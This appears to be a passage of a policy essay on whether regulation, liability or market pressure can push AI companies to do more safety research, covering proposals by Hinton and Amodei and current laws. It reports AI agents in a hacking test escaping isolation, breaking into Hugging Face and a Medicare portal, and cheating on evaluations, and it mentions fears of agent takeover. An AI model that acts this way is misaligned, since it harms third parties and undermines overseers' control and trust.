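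Anthropic has also retreated from a commitment. In February 2026 it dropped its promises to pause whether or not its rivals did, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). One would expect this from the payoff table, since a company that pauses alone loses ground. However, the promises concerned restraint in building models, so dropping them is not evidence that Anthropic cut its safety research.

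### The break-ins and the call to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. About 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack, according to METR's investigation. OpenAI said the system had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" and had found secret information it could use to cheat, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

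Hugging Face and Medicare's patients suffered from tests and agents they had not chosen to rely on, so the break-ins are real, if fairly small, examples of an externality. But they don't show how much OpenAI spent on safety research, since a company could spend a great deal and still fail to prevent an attack like this.

The same goes for the cheating rates that Gray Swan, a security start-up, published in December 2026 in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. A defender of the market could say that three leading companies have got cheating below 10%, and that OpenAI had the lowest rate only months after its agents' break-ins. But companies are also selling models that cheat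 in more than half of runs, so customers evidently don't insist on honesty. Google had the same research available for both of its models, yet their rates differ by a factor of nearly eight, which is a good reason not to use these rates as a measure of research effort.

Amodei took the Hugging Face attack as a warning to the whole industry, and noted that less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. The attack was one reason. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

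Amodei proposed that every leading company give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, and Sam Altman soon said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well. His own company faces the same prisoner's dilemma as its competitors, and he thought a coordinated slowdown would let them all do this safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

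Some employees share this view. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other labs signed a letter in July saying that society might need the option to buy time (Reece, 2026). Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", according to ABC News. Departures like his may put pressure on the companies, as Amodei's theory predicts, but they also take people away from safety research.

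In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the danger of commercial incentives but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead might gain from an agreement that preserved the current ranking. That is a reason to examine the terms of any agreement, but it doesn't make Amodei's account of the incentives less accurate.

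Anthropic's behaviour since then has been mixed. In early November it was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure the model met safety standards (PBS News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

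The delay is a counterexample to the idea that no company will slow down alone. It is weaker evidence for the invisible hand, because Amodei describes such decisions as sacrificing revenue for Anthropic's mission. If he is right, something other than profit caused the delay, and a rival without the same mission would have no reason to copy it unless customers or staff demanded it. Amodei also doesn't expect voluntary restraint to be enough. In his plan, he asks the US government to consider exempting companies from competition law so that they can agree to slow down together.

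## Whether only regulation can force companies to do more

Amodei's request for an exemption from competition law suggests that companies may need the state's help even to do something they want to do, whereas Hinton's claim was about making them act against their wishes. A law can restrict AI companies without leading to any safety research, so whether his claim holds depends on what kind of law he had in mind.

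### How a rule could produce research

A government could require each leading company to use a fixed share of its compute for safety, which is the rule closest to Hinton's demand for a third. In July, Anthropic used roughly 6 of every 100 units of its research compute for safety. To reach a third without cutting its other research, a company with that split would have to raise the 6 units to 47, nearly eight times as much. If it couldn't get more compute, it would have to cut its other research by about 29%.

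Such a quota would be easy to cheat. A company could relabel its work on making agents reliable for customers as safety research, and an inspector would struggle to object because the two overlap. The company could also run huge, pointless experiments, since the quota would be based on compute rather than results.

Pre-release approval works less directly. Under this rule, a company may not release a model until an authority accepts evidence that the model is safe, so the company does the research to get that evidence. Suppose a new model would earn $500 million a month in profit. If a $1 billion research programme got the model approved three months sooner, the company would earn an extra $1.5 billion from the model, so it would have a financial reason to fund the research.

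Something similar happened with medicines. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the power of the technology industry, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. In an earlier list of lessons from drug regulation, the institute (2024) called approval before sale potentially the most powerful point to intervene, because companies have the most reason to comply then.

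But a company will pay only for research that helps it win approval. If the authority accepts a simple checklist, the company will learn to complete it. If the authority demands proof that a superintelligence would stay under human control, nobody can supply it, and the rule becomes a ban. Approval therefore produces useful research only if the standard requires more than companies can already do but no more than they could learn to do.

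A government could also make companies disclose their safety plans, test results and accidents. This wouldn't force them to do any research, but it would help others put pressure on them. Outsiders know Anthropic's 6% only because the company chose to publish it. If every lab had to publish the equivalent figure, customers, employees and voters could see which was doing the least.

### Hinton's proposals

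Around the end of 2025, Hinton told CNN's Jake Tapper that the least the government could do was make big companies test their chatbots properly before releasing them, according to The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Sounds Alarm on Trump’s ‘Crazy’ Tech Strategy*. He gave the example of chatbots that had encouraged children to kill themselves. Testing can reveal a failure like that, but somebody still has to work out how to prevent it.

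In July 2026 he urged state lawmakers to steer developers towards well-behaved models. He likes to compare regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes, and told the Atlantic that the purpose of regulation "is not to stop people developing things", as Ma reports. In an October interview summarised in 虎嗅网's *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), he proposed something much closer to repairing the invisible hand than to replacing it, saying that governments should use regulation, taxes and incentives so that companies make more money by doing things that are good for society.

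Hinton made his strictest proposal after a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders convened for senators of both parties on 16 September. The other speakers included the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only a year left to act. He later said the senators had responded well to a comparison with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States.

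On 6 October he made the comparison himself on the podcast Smart Girl Dumb Questions. He said a drug company must do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, and that AI should face at least the same requirement (凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026)). He was slightly more hopeful about politics after the briefing but conceded that the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI.

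Approval before release leaves a large gap, however, because a model can do harm while its makers are still testing it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. According to 虎嗅网, Hinton said that a model sitting in a file does nothing, and that the danger begins when the company runs it. He also doesn't think an off switch would be enough. In September, a single Republican objection stopped a senator from fast-tracking a bill that would have let the government shut down dangerous AI systems. Hinton told CNN that week that such a switch wouldn't work in the long run (The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026)).

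A letter that Hinton and more than 400 others signed on 13 October calls for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems during testing. The body would also record every security incident in which containment fails and eventually make it public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). The letter also calls for more safety research, but the body it describes would collect reports rather than order anyone to do research. None of these proposals repeats Hinton's demand for a third of compute.

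### What the rules require

As of December 2026, no major measure fills that gap. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a safety standard. It requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Reducing the risks might require new research, but a company doesn't need anyone's approval before releasing a model.

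| Measure | Main duties for leading developers | Largest fine | Minimum for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Much the same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
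| White House Accord | Internal controls, monitoring, independent audits, board oversight | None; voluntary | None announced |

In August, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine about every eight minutes, whereas a fine of 3% of a year's revenue would be nearly $2 billion.

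The European Commission could not impose its fines until August 2026, and the extent of its powers is still unclear. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Act, like Hinton's approval scheme, would not cover it.

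The American state laws mostly require disclosure. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), calls both transparency legislation, and Anthropic supported them. They apply in full only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and they define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. That definition is already out of date. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

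At the federal level, the rules are voluntary. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the accord was "morally binding" and left room for later legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

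The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported on 3 December. These teams could at least do research, though a team of three people would apparently satisfy the agreement. The government also reviews advanced models under an executive order of 2 June, but that scheme is voluntary too, and in September a coalition was still asking the White House to publish the scheme's terms, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

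Laws so far mostly require companies to describe their precautions, so Hinton's view that regulation could force them to do more research is largely untested.

### The case against an approval agency

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, calls the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn quotes him as predicting "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", and a disadvantage against China, which would not adopt the same limits.

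The FDA comparison makes Sacks's argument stronger. Amodei says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and complains in the same essay that this is too slow for the medicines AI will help to discover. Hinton thinks there may be only a year or two left to prepare for much more dangerous AI. An AI agency that worked at the FDA's pace would not approve its first model until long after that, when the model would be obsolete. Hinton presumably wants the FDA's burden of proof and not its timetable, but an agency would still need some time to check evidence thoroughly.

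Amodei prefers a comparison with aircraft. He would require independent testers to examine models above a certain size for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release that posed unacceptable risks. To reduce delays, it could license several private testing organisations instead of doing all the testing itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

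Sacks also accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. In *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, the consultant Eric Miller argues that this could happen because only rich companies could afford the tests. Smaller firms that rely on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, would have to become customers of companies like Anthropic. If testing cost $50 million, for example, that would be 10% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million but less than 0.1% for Anthropic.

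Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones, which are usually exempt. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, points out that start-ups dispute whether the exemptions spare them the burden (Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*). Exemptions also reduce safety, because a small company could make a dangerous model by training it to imitate a larger one, a technique Hinton helped to invent.

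It is hard to tell from the companies' behaviour whether capture is their motive. They have opposed specific rules, which doesn't suggest that they are eager to use regulation as protection. But by August some labs were publicly asking governments to regulate them, according to The Irish Times (2026). They may have been frightened, or they may have expected to gain. The content of a rule is better evidence of capture than the motives of its supporters. A test that costs every company the same amount favours big companies, while a test whose cost grows with the power of the model favours them much less.

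Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. Frazier gives the example of bills in Utah and Washington that would make chatbot companions remind people, as often as every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders work, and users may learn to ignore them. Frazier wants laws to include expiry dates and to fund research into whether they work.

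Pre-release approval avoids part of this problem because the company has to find the evidence and the official only has to judge it, though judging it may still be very hard. A drug trial can count how many patients recover, and a patient's liver responds to a drug the same way inside a trial as outside it. But Hinton worries that training may teach an intelligent model how to pass evaluations instead of how to behave. Until researchers can tell the difference, an agency might approve a dangerous model in good faith. This is a good reason not to rely on the agency's approval, but also to make companies do the research.

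Kahn answers Sacks by pointing to other industries. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and most people are glad that drivers need licences. Few people doubt that an industry can survive regulation, but these examples don't show that officials could regulate AI as effectively as kitchens, where everyone already knows what causes food poisoning. Medicine is a better precedent because its rules helped to create such knowledge.

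### China

The danger of falling behind China is a stronger objection to some rules than to others. The best Chinese models that anyone can download are some months behind the leading American ones. A three-week review would use up little of that lead, but a year-long review could use up all of it. Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, but this doesn't answer Sacks, because such labels hardly slow down a company building a more powerful model. Kahn's comparison with the Cold War is a better answer, since the United States did not lose it despite regulating nuclear material fairly strictly.

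*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Hinton rejects the argument that companies must keep developing AI in case China gets ahead. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he argued that no government wants AI to take control from people, so even rivals should cooperate to prevent it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to avoid nuclear war. He also thinks that making AI benevolent may need different methods from making it more intelligent. If so, a country could share its safety research without giving away its lead.

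Safety research and commercial research are not always separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and Amodei helped to develop for safety, also made chatbots worth buying. Countries with a shared interest don't always cooperate, as Hinton's own example of climate change shows. But his argument weakens the claim that competition with China is a reason not to require companies to do safety research. If Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI as much as American leaders do, they have their own reasons to pay for the same research.

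### Other ways to get more research

Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, is the strongest challenge to Hinton's claim that only regulation can force companies to do more. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the state wins, other companies will have a new reason to study how to contain their agents, although no legislature has told them to. A settlement could also include a promise by OpenAI to study containment.

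Liability works less well for the disasters that worry Hinton most, because a court can't take more than a company is worth, and no courts would exist after human extinction. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that judges should therefore award extra damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. If an accident had a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the company would pay another $1 billion. But the judge would have to estimate that chance, and Hinton and his critics agree that nobody knows how to do so.

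Liability also needs the state, which supplies the courts and, in this case, is the plaintiff. Hinton's claim that only regulation can force companies to do more can stand if liability counts as regulation, but it is probably wrong if regulation means rules that officials write in advance, at least for harms small enough for a company to pay for.

An insurer could demand safety research as a condition of cover, but a company could avoid the demand by going without insurance. Governments can prevent this by making cover compulsory. Since 1957 American law has required the operators of large nuclear power stations to have financial cover for accidents, while limiting their liability. Insurers would also need to estimate the odds to set a price, and they could not do so any better than the judge.

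Agreements between companies can be binding if the penalty for breaking them is large enough. In the payoff table in the previous section, a company gained $20 billion by cutting its safety research while its rival kept its own. A contract with a $25 billion penalty would make that cut unprofitable. But a company that refused to sign the contract could still make the cut, and those that signed would need a court to enforce the penalty and perhaps an exemption from competition law. The White House Accord has no penalty to enforce. The employees who signed July's letter wanted something milder than a binding contract, according to the policy specialist Peter Wildeford, who told Fortune (2026) that they wanted the option to slow down later with support from a third party.

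Governments could also get more safety research done without compelling companies to do it. They can pay university researchers to study loss of control, just as they pay for research into diseases that drug companies neglect. This requires taxes but no AI regulation. So far the sums are tiny compared with what companies spend. The UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025, while Anthropic alone has committed $1 trillion to infrastructure, according to Kennedy. Academics also need access to the most advanced models, which companies can refuse. In October 2024 Hinton suggested that governments make companies provide computing facilities for outside researchers. That would solve part of this problem, but it would require regulation.

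In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for more work on societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks, and urge governments to reform institutions. Resilience means making society better able to withstand harm, for example by securing hospital computers or checking orders for synthetic DNA. It doesn't force AI companies to do anything. Businesses can do some of the work themselves, but much of it needs public money or law. Resilience would have limited the damage from a break-in like July's even if OpenAI had done no safety research. Against a superintelligence that wanted control, it would probably do no more than delay the takeover, but Kapoor and his colleagues don't assume that progress in AI will lead to a superintelligence.
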